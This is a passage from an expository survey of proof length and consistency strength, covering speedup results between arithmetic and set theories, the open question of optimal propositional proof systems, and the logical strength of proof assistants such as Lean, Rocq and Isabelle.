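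For a GB proof of m symbols, the shortest ZFC proof can thus be as long as an exponential tower whose height is proportional to √m. Solovay proved in 1990 that a tower of height proportional to √m is also an upper limit. According to Pudlák, such towers seem typical of conservation results that depend on removing cuts and have no known direct proof.

### Arithmetic with sets, and induction for existential formulas

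The theory ACA₀ extends PA in the way that GB extends ZFC. It has the same set-existence axioms as ACA, but allows induction only for sets. The same argument gives a tower-of-exponentials speedup over PA. ACA allows induction for every formula, so it can prove that every number is good. It then proves Con(PA), so it is not conservative over PA.

*ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc* (Solovay, 2002) quotes a simpler example of the speedup from Friedman. Let A(n) state that arithmetic with induction of level n is consistent. Any proof of A(n) in PA takes at least n bits, but ACA₀ can prove A(2ⁿ) in at most a small constant times n bits. The lower bound follows from Gödel's second theorem. Induction of level n is not enough to prove A(n), so the proof needs an induction axiom with more than n alternating quantifiers, and that axiom alone has more than n symbols. With the lemmas about jumps,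 one can replace 2ⁿ by tower(n).

PRA and arithmetic with induction for existential formulas (induction of level 1) prove the same sentences of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test", but here too the shortest proofs in PRA can be longer by a tower of exponentials. Caldon and Ignjatović proved this speedup in *On mathematical instrumentalism* (2005), in work that goes back to Ignjatović's 1990 thesis.

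The list of ever faster functions that starts with doubling, powers and towers shows where this speedup comes from. Suppose the kth function has a value for every input. The next function repeats it, so induction on "there is a value after n repetitions" shows that the next one always has a value too. This step works for every k, but the theory cannot conclude that all the functions have values everywhere, because it would then prove the same of the Ackermann function. It can still use jumps to prove that the function at position tower(n) always has a value, in a number of symbols bounded by a fixed power of n. PRA would have to define that function by roughly tower(n) nested recursions, so its proof needs roughly that many symbols.

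### Infinite objects at polynomial cost

Adding infinite sets to arithmetic can have a much smaller effect on proof length. The theory RCA₀ has induction of level 1 and the sets of numbers that a program can compute from sets already given. It is the usual starting point for reverse mathematics, which studies which axioms about sets a theorem requires. Weak König's lemma states that every infinite tree of finite sequences of zeros and ones has an infinite path. Adding this lemma to RCA₀ gives WKL₀, which can prove, for example, that every cover of the interval from 0 to 1 by open sets contains a finite subcover.

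Some infinite trees have no path that a program can compute, so RCA₀ cannot always define one. Jeremy Avigad translated the proofs anyway, using a method called forcing. An infinite subtree gives partial information about a path by ruling out some directions. The translation replaces each statement in the proof with a statement about which subtrees guarantee it. Each rule of inference then becomes a short derivation in RCA₀, and the translation of a sentence that mentions only numbers is equivalent to the original sentence. The translated proof is at most polynomially longer than the original. Caldon and Ignjatović likewise found that powerful theories from reverse mathematics have only polynomial speedup over induction of level 1.

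The infinite form of Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if we give every pair of natural numbers one of two colours, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues proved that adding it to WKL₀ also shortens proofs at most polynomially for sentences about numbers of the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes this test", and for some sentences that also mention sets. They point out that a large speedup would have limited the practical relevance of the earlier conservation result. The extension is not conservative over RCA₀ for all sentences, because Ramsey's theorem implies a principle that RCA₀ does not prove, about finding a common bound for finitely many witnesses.

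For sentences that PRA can handle, the costs of removing each addition are as follows:

| Addition | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|
| Induction for existential formulas, added to PRA | tower |
| Computable sets | polynomial |
| Paths through infinite trees | polynomial |
| Ramsey's theorem for pairs | polynomial |

Many philosophers identify PRA with the finite methods that Hilbert had in mind. If they are right, an induction principle about numbers, not infinite sets, makes these proofs hard to turn into finite ones.

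### Ramsey's theorem over a weaker theory

Removing Ramsey's theorem from a proof can make the proof much longer if the base theory has less induction. RCA₀* has induction only for properties that a simple mechanical test can check, together with an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. In this theory, a set counts as infinite if it contains arbitrarily large numbers. Choosing k elements from such a set, one after another, requires induction on an existential statement, so RCA₀* cannot prove that, for every k, every infinite set has a subset of k elements. A number k is reachable if every infinite set has a subset of k elements.

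Kołodziejczyk and colleagues use Ramsey's theorem to show that if k is reachable, so is 2ᵏ:

1. Suppose 2^(k/2) is not reachable. Then some infinite set A has no subset of that size.
2. Colour the pairs of numbers below 2^(k/2) so that no k numbers have all their pairs in one colour. A standard argument about random colourings shows that this is possible.
3. The elements of A divide the natural numbers into intervals, which we can number from 0. There are fewer than 2^(k/2) of them. Give any two numbers from different intervals the colour that step 2 gives to the numbers of their intervals.
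4. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour. Keep at most one of its elements from each interval. If k elements remained, the numbers of their intervals would contradict step 2. So k is not reachable either.

If k is reachable, then so is 2^(k/2). Since twice a reachable number is also reachable, 2ᵏ is reachable as well.

Therefore, if tower(k) is reachable, so is tower(k + 1), and the lemmas about jumps apply again. With Ramsey's theorem added, RCA₀* has a proof that tower(tower(tower(n))) exists whose number of symbols is bounded by a fixed power of n. Without Ramsey's theorem, any proof in RCA₀* has at least tower(n)ᵃ symbols, for some fixed a > 0. The sentence being proved states only that a number exists and does not mention proofs.

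Over RCA₀ there is no such speedup, because induction already makes every number reachable. Whether a principle greatly shortens proofs therefore depends on what the base theory can prove without it.

Whether a stronger theory has much shorter proofs also depends on finite combinatorics. The chain-antichain principle states that any partial order on the natural numbers has an infinite set in which all elements are comparable or no two are. In the finite version, k(k − 1) elements are enough to guarantee k elements that are all comparable or all incomparable, whereas Ramsey's theorem needs exponentially many. Kowalik (2025), in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, proved that adding this principle to RCA₀* gives at most polynomial speedup.

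Ramsey's theorem for pairs also splits into two parts, which shorten proofs by different amounts. A colouring is stable on a set if, for each element, all but finitely many of the pairs it forms with other elements of the set have the same colour. The cohesive theorem states that every colouring is stable on some infinite set, and the stable theorem states that every stable colouring has an infinite set whose pairs all have one colour. Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, showed that the cohesive theorem gives a tower speedup over RCA₀*, while the stable theorem gives only a polynomial one. The stable theorem enlarges the set of reachable numbers, but only by functions such as x^(log x), which grow more slowly than exponentials.

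Their analysis also showed that the chain-antichain principle, which implies the cohesive theorem over RCA₀, does not imply it over RCA₀*. This is because, of the two, only the cohesive theorem makes 2ᵏ reachable whenever k is.

### Adding a truth predicate to PA

One can also extend PA with a predicate "true" for its sentences and an axiom for each logical symbol, like the rules for truth lists. If induction does not apply to formulas that contain the new predicate, the extension is conservative. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło (2019), in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility*, proved that this extension shortens proofs at most polynomially, which answered a question Enayat had posed in 2012. They also proved the same bound for two theories in which "true" can apply to sentences that contain "true".

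Small changes to the axioms give very different results:

| Base theory | Axioms about truth | Effect on arithmetical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| PA | Rules for the logical symbols | polynomial speedup at most |
| PA | The same, and induction holds for every arithmetical formula, as judged by "true" | tower |
| A theory with finitely many axioms | Rules for the logical symbols | tower |
| PA | The same, with ordinary induction for formulas containing "true" | proves Con(PA), so not conservative |

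To get a tower-sized speedup, the theory has to prove that all the axioms of the base theory are true. If there are finitely many axioms, it can prove them true one by one. The numbers x for which every proof of at most x symbols has only true lines then serve as the good numbers in the argument for GB. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and the rules for the logical symbols are not enough to prove that they are all true. The extra axiom in the second row states that they are.

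Without that axiom, PA can reproduce an n-symbol proof of an arithmetical sentence as follows:

1. The proof uses only axioms of at most n symbols, and PA can verify by calculation that the proof exists.
2. PA proves that any arithmetical sentence with such a proof also follows from the axioms of PA up to a certain length, which is at most a fixed power of n. It does this by adding a truth predicate to structures that satisfy those axioms.
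3. PA can define truth up to any fixed depth, and so it proves that the consequences of those axioms are true up to the depth of the sentence.
4. The sentence is therefore true, and PA derives the sentence itself.

Each step takes at most a fixed power of n symbols.

GB cannot be translated into ZFC in this way. Because GB has finitely many axioms, proving their translations would require only finitely many axioms of ZFC. ZFC proves that any finite set of its axioms is consistent, so it would also prove that GB is consistent, and hence that ZFC is consistent.

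### The same theorems from different axioms

Even a translation that leaves every sentence unchanged can make proofs much longer if the larger theory's axioms have only long proofs in the smaller theory. Enayat and colleagues mention the theory that adds Con(PA, tower(n)) to PA as an axiom for every n. If PA is consistent, it already proves all these sentences, so the two theories have the same theorems. But the new axioms shorten some proofs by a tower of exponentials.

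Those axioms were chosen for their long proofs. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, found a large difference in proof length between axiomatizations that logicians actually use. One standard axiomatization of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, uses induction for every formula in its language. Another replaces induction with an axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, … or p − 1 when divided by p. Both prove every true sentence about addition.

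The sentences that separate them state that every number can be divided with remainder by each number from 1 to 2^(2ⁿ). To express this without a multiplication sign, Daoud and Pakhomov first define multiplication by 0, 1 and 2 as repeated addition. They then write larger multipliers as ab + c, where a, b and c are multipliers already defined. Each round of this step squares the largest multiplier, so n rounds reach 2^(2ⁿ). Solovay's trick for repeated definitions keeps the formula's length below a fixed power of n.

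With induction, the proof is also polynomial in n. Given a quotient and remainder for x, we get those for x + 1 by either adding one to the remainder or adding one to the quotient and resetting the remainder to 0. In the other axiomatization, the proof needs the axiom for some prime p above 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹), and that axiom has about p² symbols. For n = 9, this is more than 10¹⁵⁰ symbols.

The theory of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of the real numbers, behaves similarly. One can base it either on the principle that every nonempty definable set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, or on axioms saying that polynomials of odd degree have roots. The sentence that 2 has a yth root for every y from 2 to 2^(2ⁿ) has a short proof from the least upper bound principle. A proof from the axioms about odd degrees must use one for polynomials of degree more than half of 2^(2ⁿ).

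In both cases the speedup is at least doubly exponential, meaning that a proof of m symbols can grow to 2^(2^(mᵃ)) symbols for some fixed a > 0. For Presburger arithmetic, Daoud and Pakhomov also show that the speedup is at most triply exponential. The two patterns that Kołodziejczyk and colleagues describe are therefore not the only ones, at least for decidable theories, which cannot express their own consistency.

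### How much strength do ordinary theorems use?

Mathematicians often use axioms far stronger than a theorem seems to need. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem draws on general tools that Alexander Grothendieck developed. The published foundations of these tools assume universes, which are sets large enough to satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Universes require inaccessible cardinals. The philosopher Colin McLarty showed that finite-order arithmetic, which is much weaker than ZFC, is enough for the tools themselves.

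Friedman conjectured in 1999 that every theorem in the journal *Annals of Mathematics* that concerns only finite objects is provable in elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PRA. Elementary arithmetic has addition, multiplication and powers, with induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. For sentences of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test", the theory proves the same theorems as RCA₀*.

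Elementary arithmetic cannot prove that the tower function has a value for every input. It therefore cannot prove the general cut-elimination theorem, which is about finite proofs but requires growth that fast. The conjecture is about what mathematicians tend to publish, and a single theorem in the journal could refute it.

Even if Friedman is right, the proofs in elementary arithmetic may be too long to use. Adding Ramsey's theorem for pairs to RCA₀* yields no new existential theorems, yet some proofs grow by a tower of exponentials without it. For theories that are not conservative over elementary arithmetic, such as PRA and PA, no computable function limits the growth. Fermat's Last Theorem may therefore be provable without strong axioms but still need them for a proof that someone could read or a computer could check.

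## Whether one proof system can be best, since 1989

No theory of arithmetic has the best proof lengths, because adding any sentence that it does not prove shortens some of its proofs by more than any computable function. The question is harder for statements that a finite check can settle, since the check limits how long a proof has to be. In 1989 Krajíček and Pudlák asked whether some proof system for such statements is the best possible, ignoring polynomial differences in length, and this is still unknown.

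### Proofs of tautologies

A propositional formula combines variables, each either true or false, using "not", "and" and "or". It is a tautology if, like "p or not p", it is true for all values of its variables. A truth table shows whether a formula is a tautology, but for n variables it has 2ⁿ rows.

In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as any polynomial-time checker that reads a string and outputs a formula, and whose possible outputs are exactly the tautologies. The string is a proof of the formula. Truth tables fit this definition, and so do textbook systems of axioms and rules, known as Frege systems. Strings that are not ordinary proofs can count as proofs of some trivial tautology. If ZFC is consistent, it also gives a proof system, in which a proof of φ is a ZFC proof of the sentence "φ is a tautology". The checker has to be sound, but the definition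 does not require that anyone can prove this.

Cook and Reckhow showed that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP. The class coNP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a justification for a "no" answer. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, which would imply P ≠ NP.

### Simulation and optimality

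A system P simulates a system R if every tautology with an R-proof of n symbols has a P-proof of length at most a fixed polynomial in n. For example, Frege systems simulate truth tables. For each row of the table for a tautology φ, a Frege system can derive "if the variables have these values, then φ" by working from the smallest parts of φ up to the whole formula. It then merges rows that differ in only one variable until φ is left with no conditions. This proof is at most polynomially longer than the table. Truth tables do not simulate Frege systems, because "p₁ or not p₁ or p₂ or … or pₙ" has a short Frege proof but a table of 2ⁿ rows.

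A proof system is optimal if it simulates every other system. It is p-optimal if, for every other system, a polynomial-time program can also translate that system's proofs into its own. Pudlák illustrates the difference with satisfiable formulas. A formula is satisfiable if it is true for at least one choice of values for its variables, and in the standard system, the proof is a list of such values. These proofs are always short, so the system is optimal.

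A formula can state that a number N has a factor, with variables for the factor's digits. A program can quickly test whether N is composite without finding a factor, so another system can accept the formula itself as the proof whenever N is composite. Translating this proof into the standard system would mean factoring N, so the standard system is p-optimal only if numbers can be factored in polynomial time.

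The polynomial in the definition of simulation may depend on the system being simulated. Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, shows that if one polynomial had to work for all systems, an optimal system would exist only if NP = coNP. Such a system P would have to simulate P with any tautology added as an axiom. The added tautology has a proof about as long as itself in the extended system, so P must also have a proof of it that is at most polynomially longer. The same polynomial would work for every tautology, which would give NP = coNP. Under the actual definition, NP = coNP implies that an optimal system exists, but the converse is an open problem.

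### The Krajíček–Pudlák theorem

Theories such as PA and ZFC have polynomial-length proofs of their own finite consistency statements. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that an optimal propositional proof system exists if and only if there is a consistent theory S that, for every consistent theory T, proves the finite consistency statements Con(T, n) in length polynomial in n. Both S and T must contain a certain weak arithmetic and have axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time. Joosten calls such an S a "fast consistency prover".

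Suppose first that S is a fast consistency prover. Define a system P in which a proof of φ is an S-proof of "φ is a tautology". Let R be any other system, and let T be the weak arithmetic with the added axiom "R outputs only tautologies". Given an R-proof of φ, we obtain a P-proof that is at most polynomially longer:

1. T proves that φ is a tautology, by reproducing the checker's run on the R-proof and then applying the new axiom. S can verify that T has this proof.
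2. If φ were not a tautology, some values would make it false, and T could use them to prove that φ is not a tautology. T would then have a contradiction of at most m symbols, where m is polynomial in the length of the R-proof. S can prove this implication.
3. T is consistent, because its axioms are true. By assumption, S therefore has a proof of Con(T, m) whose length is polynomial in m.
4. Together, these steps give an S-proof that φ is a tautology.

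For the other direction, suppose that P is an optimal system. Let S be the weak arithmetic with the added axiom "P outputs only tautologies", and let T be any consistent theory:

1. For each n, a program can write down a propositional formula stating that no string of at most n symbols is a proof of a contradiction in T. Its variables stand for the bits of the string and the steps of the proof checker. The checker runs in polynomial time, so the formula has polynomial length.
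2. Since T is consistent, these formulas are tautologies, and some proof system accepts them as axioms. P simulates that system, so P has polynomial-length proofs of them.
3. S can verify such a P-proof by calculation. It then uses its axiom to conclude that the formula is a tautology, and derives Con(T, n).

Joosten finds it hard to believe that a fast consistency prover exists. If T is much stronger than S, for example because T assumes that enormous cardinals exist, it is unclear what S could do except check every string. But nobody has proved that no such prover exists, and according to Joosten, even the very weak theory Q has not been ruled out.

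### Consequences of an optimal system

*The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) reviews what logicians know about the question. Johannes Köbler, Jochen Messner and Jacobo Torán showed in 2003 that an optimal proof system exists if NEE = coNEE. This is the counterpart of NP = coNP for doubly exponential time, and is a weaker assumption because NP = coNP implies it. Few complexity theorists expect either equation to hold, but an optimal system could exist even if P ≠ NP.

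An optimal system would also provide complete problems for classes in which nobody has found one. A problem in a class is complete if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. One such class consists of pairs of NP problems that never both have the answer "yes" on the same input. An optimal system P gives a complete pair. Given a formula φ and a number m, the first problem is whether φ has a P-proof of at most m symbols, and the second is whether some values of its variables make φ false. The answers cannot both be "yes", because P is sound.

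Another class consists of search problems in which a solution always exists and is easy to check. Examples include finding a factor of a composite number and finding two inputs with the same output for a program that has more possible inputs than outputs. In each case, some mathematical principle guarantees a solution. If a p-optimal system for satisfiable formulas existed, all these problems would reduce to a single one. Pudlák considers this unlikely, because one principle would then have to guarantee solutions to every problem of this kind.

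Pudlák also argues from experience with particular systems. Allowing richer formulas in proofs usually seems to make a system stronger, and logicians have proved that it does for some weak systems. There seems to be no limit to how expressive formulas can be, so there may be no limit to how efficient proof systems can be.

These arguments are suggestive but not strong, and Pudlák concedes that belief in such conjectures is "based on subjective feelings". Pudlák also mentions the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another unproved assumption that complexity theorists have relied on. It states that no algorithm can decide in less than exponential time whether certain simple formulas are satisfiable. In October 2026 OpenAI said its models had disproved it, and independent researchers were examining the claim, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science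 Assumption* (2026). A disproof would not settle whether an optimal system exists, but it would be a reason not to rely too heavily on expert opinion in this field.

### One bit of advice

In 2007 Cook and Krajíček constructed an optimal system whose checker receives one extra bit for each possible proof length. A proof in this system contains the name of another checker and a string for that checker to read. Padding makes the proof's total length encode both the checker's name and the string's length n. The extra bit records whether the named checker outputs only tautologies on strings of n symbols. If it does, the system runs that checker on the string and accepts the result. A sound checker passes this test at every length, so the system simulates every other system.

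The obstacle to an ordinary optimal system is therefore recognising which checkers are sound. However, the construction is not good evidence that such a system exists. It works for any set of strings that a program can list, and Messner proved in 1999 that some of these sets have no optimal system without advice.

An optimal algorithm could replace the extra bit. Here an algorithm for tautologies must accept every tautology and nothing else, but it may run forever on other formulas. It is optimal if, on tautologies, it is at most polynomially slower than any other such algorithm. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that one exists if and only if there is a p-optimal proof system:

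- Suppose there is an optimal algorithm. For any sound checker, the formulas stating that it outputs only tautologies on strings of n symbols follow a simple pattern, so some algorithm accepts them quickly. The optimal algorithm must then accept them in polynomial time too, and a record of its run can take the place of the advice bit.
- Suppose there is a p-optimal system P. To test a formula, run all programs in parallel until one outputs a P-proof of it. Any rival algorithm's successful runs count as proofs in some system. One of the programs carries out such a run and translates it into a P-proof, so the parallel search is at most polynomially slower than the rival.

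Monroe (2009), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, gives another condition equivalent to there being no p-optimal system. It concerns statements that a machine that can guess has no accepting run of at most t steps on a given input. The condition is that, for every algorithm that recognises the true statements of this form, some machine has no accepting run of any length on some input, yet the algorithm's running time on the statements about that machine and input grows faster than any polynomial in t.

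If we find a blind spot, we can make the algorithm accept that case immediately, but the improved algorithm has another blind spot. Similarly, no program recognises all the machines that never halt. Monroe regards this resemblance as weak evidence that no system is p-optimal.

### How much stronger must the other theory be?

Pudlák conjectures that no optimal system exists. By the 1989 theorem, this means that for every theory S there is a theory T whose finite consistency statements have no polynomial-length proofs in S. A stronger conjecture says this holds for every T that proves Con(S). It would imply, for example, that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements of PA + Con(PA). Even this special case is open, and Freund and Pakhomov note that it would imply NP ≠ coNP.

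S can have polynomial-length proofs of T's finite consistency even when T has an axiom that S cannot prove. Pavel Hrubeš showed this for theories S that have finitely many axioms and can encode finite lists. However strong an extension of S we choose, there is a true universal sentence that the extension cannot prove. If we add this sentence to S, S can still prove the finite consistency of the resulting theory in polynomial length. The sentence refers to its own proofs.

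Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example for PA. Let F be the function at stage ε₀, which eventually exceeds every function that PA proves total. The slow consistency of PA is the statement that, for every x, if F(x) has a value, then arithmetic with induction of level x is consistent. PA cannot prove this statement, and adding it to PA does not make Con(PA) provable. But PA has polynomial-length proofs that PA with slow consistency has no contradiction of at most n symbols:

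1. Arithmetic with induction of level 1 proves that, for every n, if F(n) has a value, then PA with slow consistency has no contradiction of at most n symbols.
2. PA proves that F(n) has a value in a number of symbols polynomial in n, by a method similar to the lemmas about jumps.

The first step fails for ordinary consistency, so this method cannot refute Pudlák's stronger conjecture. But it shows that a theory can have short proofs of the finite consistency of a stronger theory, even when the added axiom is natural.

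### When a program can only list the axioms

Joosten proves that no best theory exists if a program only has to list the axioms, not recognise them. For every sound theory S of this more general kind, there is a sound theory T such that the length of the shortest proof of Con(T, n) in S grows faster than any computable function.

The axioms of T include every theorem of S. To see why Con(T, n) is hard to prove in S, let h be a computable function and let D(n) be the sentence "this sentence has no proof in S of at most h(n) symbols". If D(n) had a proof that short, then, as with G(N), S would prove both D(n) and that D(n) has such a proof. Both theorems would be axioms of T, so T would have a short proof of a contradiction. S can formalize this argument, so it can quickly derive D(n) from a finite consistency statement for T. But every proof of D(n) in S has more than h(n) symbols, so every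 proof of the finite consistency statement in S must be almost that long.

This argument does not apply to theories whose proofs a computer can check. To recognise an axiom of T, we would have to find a proof of it in S, which could be arbitrarily long. If a program can recognise the axioms of T in polynomial time, exhaustive search gives a proof of Con(T, n) of roughly exponential length. The gap between two such theories is therefore at most exponential. It is not known whether the gap must sometimes be more than polynomial.

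### The state of the question in 2026

Proving that there is no optimal system would also prove P ≠ NP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that complexity theorists had seen this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP gives a lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate certain polynomials, not on the length of proofs. P versus NP remains open, and an Oxford researcher cited in a news report, 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, thinks that it will require new methods.

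Many proofs in complexity theory remain valid when every program can consult the same fixed database, known as an oracle, in a single step, whatever the oracle contains. Such proofs cannot settle whether an optimal system exists, because the answer depends on the oracle. Egidy and Christian Glaßer constructed an oracle in 2025 with which tautologies have no optimal system, and Egidy constructed another in 2026 with which they have a p-optimal one.

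Even if no system is optimal, there may be no general method for improving a given system. Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, studies programs that turn any proof system into another that the original cannot simulate. Such a program would show that no optimal system exists. However, Egidy constructs an oracle relative to which there is neither an optimal system nor such a program. But such programs exist for essentially all the sets that provably lack an optimal system.

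Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, relates the question to busy beavers. Monroe starts with the weak arithmetic used above, with an axiom that 2ˣ always exists, and adds the true value of BB(k) as a further axiom. Once k is large enough for a k-state machine to search for contradictions in a given consistent theory T, the new theory proves T consistent, just as a bound on BB(n) would for ZFC. Monroe proves that no optimal system exists if and only if, for every sound theory S, once k is large enough, S has no polynomial-length proofs of the new theory's finite consistency statements.

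### Relying on one fixed checker

If there is no optimal system, then for any fixed checker there is another sound checker with far shorter proofs of some infinite family of tautologies. Nobody may want to prove these tautologies, so a fixed checker could still be adequate in practice. If it were not adequate, people would have to adopt a stronger one and would need a reason to believe that it is sound. If no program can improve every system, no fixed procedure could always choose the new checker for them.

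If an optimal system exists, one checker could handle all tautologies, with proofs at most polynomially longer than in any other sound checker. This might not help much in practice, because a proof of n symbols could still grow to n¹⁰⁰ symbols. The checker would also not cover theorems about all numbers, and relying on it would mean accepting that it is sound. Adding that assumption to a weak arithmetic gives polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of every consistent theory, including those with the largest cardinals.

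People might also be unable to prove that their checker has these short proofs. Monroe shows that if a theory proves that S has proofs of Con(T, n) for all large n, then it also proves that T is consistent if S is. S + Con(S) therefore cannot prove that S has such proofs for T = S + Con(S), because it would then prove its own consistency. Even if S had these short proofs, showing this would require a stronger theory.

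## The strength of the logics behind proof assistants, since 1997

A user of a proof assistant relies on one fixed checker and its underlying logic, which may be far stronger than a given theorem needs. Logicians compare such logics by consistency strength. A logic S is stronger than a logic T if S proves Con(T). The two are equiconsistent if a weak arithmetic proves that a contradiction in either would give a contradiction in the other. The main proof assistants differ greatly in consistency strength.

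### Ranking the systems

HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL are near the bottom in strength. Both use higher-order logic with an axiom of infinity. They have an infinite type of individuals and a type of truth values, and every other type consists of functions between types already built. These types need only a small part of the hierarchy of sets. V_ω contains the sets that appear at finite levels, and V_{ω+ω} contains everything that finitely many further power sets add. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) built a model in set theory and proved in Isabelle that each type corresponds to a member of V_{ω+ω}, because a new function type adds at most three power-set steps.

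According to a classical analysis, the logic is equiconsistent with Mac Lane set theory, a part of Zermelo set theory. Zermelo set theory is roughly ZFC without replacement, the axiom that if each member of a set determines one object, those objects form a set. The logic's strength comes from the axiom of infinity. Without that axiom, the logic has a model with a single individual and only finite types.

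The strength of Agda, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, is harder to determine. Its core is Martin-Löf type theory, which does not assume excluded middle, the law that every proposition is true or false. *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016) puts this theory at the level of a tiny fragment of second-order arithmetic. But Agda also allows induction-recursion, which defines a type and a function on that type at the same time. Carneiro remarks in an online discussion (Carneiro and Lau, 2025) that models of this feature need Mahlo cardinals, which are much larger than the first inaccessible cardinal. Agda's logic could still be weak, because a model in set theory gives only an upper limit on its strength. According to *Inductive and Coinductive Topological Generation with Church's thesis* (2021), constructive counterparts of inaccessible and Mahlo cardinals are far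 weaker than the classical ones.

Metamath accepts whatever axioms its users supply, and its main database uses those of ZFC, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes. In *ZFLean*, Trélat and Pouillat (2026) class Mizar with the first-order set theories. Mizar uses Tarski–Grothendieck set theory, in which every set belongs to a Grothendieck universe, so there are inaccessible cardinals above every cardinal.

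Rocq and Lean lie between ZFC and Mizar in strength. *Consistency of the Predicative Calculus of Cumulative Inductive Constructions (pCuIC)* (2017) models Rocq's type theory in ZFC with an infinite increasing sequence of inaccessible cardinals. The strength of Lean's theory is known exactly from a 2019 thesis, and Carneiro (2024) restates the result in *Lean4Lean*. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, report that the theory behind Rocq has the same strength as Lean's if one adds a version of the axiom of choice.

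| System | Consistency strength | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agda, core theory only | A tiny fragment of second-order arithmetic | *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* |
| HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | Mac Lane set theory | Benzmüller and Kirchner |
| Metamath, main database | ZFC | *From Solvers to Research* |
| Rocq with choice | Same as Lean | Bresolin and Mamino |
| Lean | ZFC with at least n inaccessible cardinals, for each n | Carneiro |
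| Mizar | ZFC with inaccessible cardinals above every cardinal | Follows from its axioms |

### A universe as an inaccessible cardinal

In Lean every object has a type. Types are objects too, so they also have types. A universe is a type whose members are types, and Lean has an infinite sequence of them, Type 0, Type 1, Type 2 and so on, each a member of the next. Another universe, Prop, contains the propositions. In a set-theoretic model, a true proposition is a set with one member and a false one is the empty set.

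Each universe contains every type that one can build from its members. Suppose A is in Type 0 and, for each a in A, B(a) is in Type 0 as well. Then Type 0 also contains the type of all functions that send each a to a member of B(a). To model Type 0, we need a level V_κ of the set hierarchy that is closed in the same way. This is where inaccessible cardinals come in. A cardinal κ is inaccessible if it is uncountable and has two properties:

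- If ρ is smaller than κ, then so is 2 to the power ρ. This keeps power sets and simple function types inside V_κ.
- Fewer than κ cardinals, each smaller than κ, never get arbitrarily close to κ. This keeps the sizes of the types B(a) bounded below κ.

ZFC proves that cardinals with the first property exist. Carneiro points out in Carneiro and Buzzard (2024) that they are not enough, because the universes they give are not closed under these function types or under inductive definitions. One such universe, V_{ω+ω}, contains the natural numbers ℕ, the power set of ℕ, the power set of that, and so on, but not the union of the whole sequence. In Lean we can define a function that sends n to the nth type in this sequence, then combine all of these types into one type in Type 0. Higher-order logic has no functions whose values are types, so its users can build each member of the sequence but cannot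 collect them all, and V_{ω+ω} is large enough for this logic.

### Translating types into sets and sets into types

In 1997 Benjamin Werner translated the type theory behind Rocq into set theory, and set theory back into the type theory. The first translation turns each universe into a level V_κ for an inaccessible κ. The second represents sets as trees, following an idea of Peter Aczel's.

A tree consists of a type A and a function that assigns a smaller tree, or branch, to each member of A. The empty set is the tree with no branches. Two trees count as equal if every branch of each equals some branch of the other, so order and repetition make no difference. A tree x is a member of y if x equals one of y's branches. Lean's main library, Mathlib, uses this construction as its model of ZFC.

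The axioms of set theory then become theorems about trees. For example, the power set of a tree whose branches are indexed by A has one branch for every function from A to Prop, because each such function defines a subset.

If the types A come from Type 0, the type of all these trees belongs to Type 1, so two universes, together with choice, are enough to model ZFC. With a third universe, trees may branch over types in Type 1, and one new tree can have all the old trees as its branches. This new tree behaves like V_κ for an inaccessible cardinal κ. In general, n + 2 universes give ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

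Carneiro's thesis proves the corresponding result for Lean, including its axioms of choice and propositional extensionality (equivalent propositions are equal). The matching set theory adds infinitely many axioms to ZFC: "there is at least one inaccessible cardinal", "there are at least two", and so on. The single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals", often used as shorthand for these, is stronger. It implies that, for every n, some V_κ satisfies ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction would use only finitely many of the separate axioms, so the single axiom implies that the theory containing them all is consistent, which that theory cannot prove itself. Likewise, each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes.

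The thesis concerned an earlier version of Lean. Carneiro writes that its soundness proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, which adds more kinds of inductive type and another rule for when two structures are equal, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Benzmüller and Kirchner also describe the theory of Lean's built-in equality as still unsettled. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, note that no program can always decide this equality, so any checker that always stops must reject some correct proofs, which loses Lean some theorems but does not endanger its consistency.

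### The same theorems about numbers

Equiconsistent theories need not prove the same theorems. ZFC and ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" are equiconsistent, but only the second proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino therefore ask how a mathematician who accepts inaccessible cardinals should regard a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. Knowing that Lean is consistent would not be enough to justify accepting the proof.

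They prove that a sentence of second-order arithmetic is provable in Lean exactly when its usual translation is provable in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Here is the argument for a sentence φ:

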